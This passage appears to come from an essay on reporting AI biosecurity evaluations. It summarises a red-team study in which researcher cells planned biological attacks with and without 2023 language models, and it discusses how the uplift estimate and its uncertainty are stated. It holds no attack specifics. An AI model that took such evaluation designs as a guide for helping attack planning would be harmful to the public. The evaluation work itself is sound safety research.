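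In one study, 12 three-person cells of researchers played attackers, each planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. They had seven weeks and could spend up to 80 hours per person. Some cells had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Plans made with a language model scored an estimated 0.22 points lower for viability on a nine-point scale than plans made with the internet alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.25 to 0.80). Applying this result to newer models, laboratory work, people with different training or people who intend to carry out an attack would require more evidence.

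The new version is much less quotable but much harder to misread. The interval includes gains of up to 0.8 points, more than a fifth of the internet-only cells' average score.

The template doesn't cover whether the participants' differences from attackers make the estimate too high or too low, which a company would want to know. Researchers could add a sentence naming the most important difference and the likely direction of its effect. For RAND's study, they could write that the participants had little reason to care whether their plans would work, so the scores may understate what determined attackers with the same skills could plan, and that the effect on the estimate of uplift is unknown.
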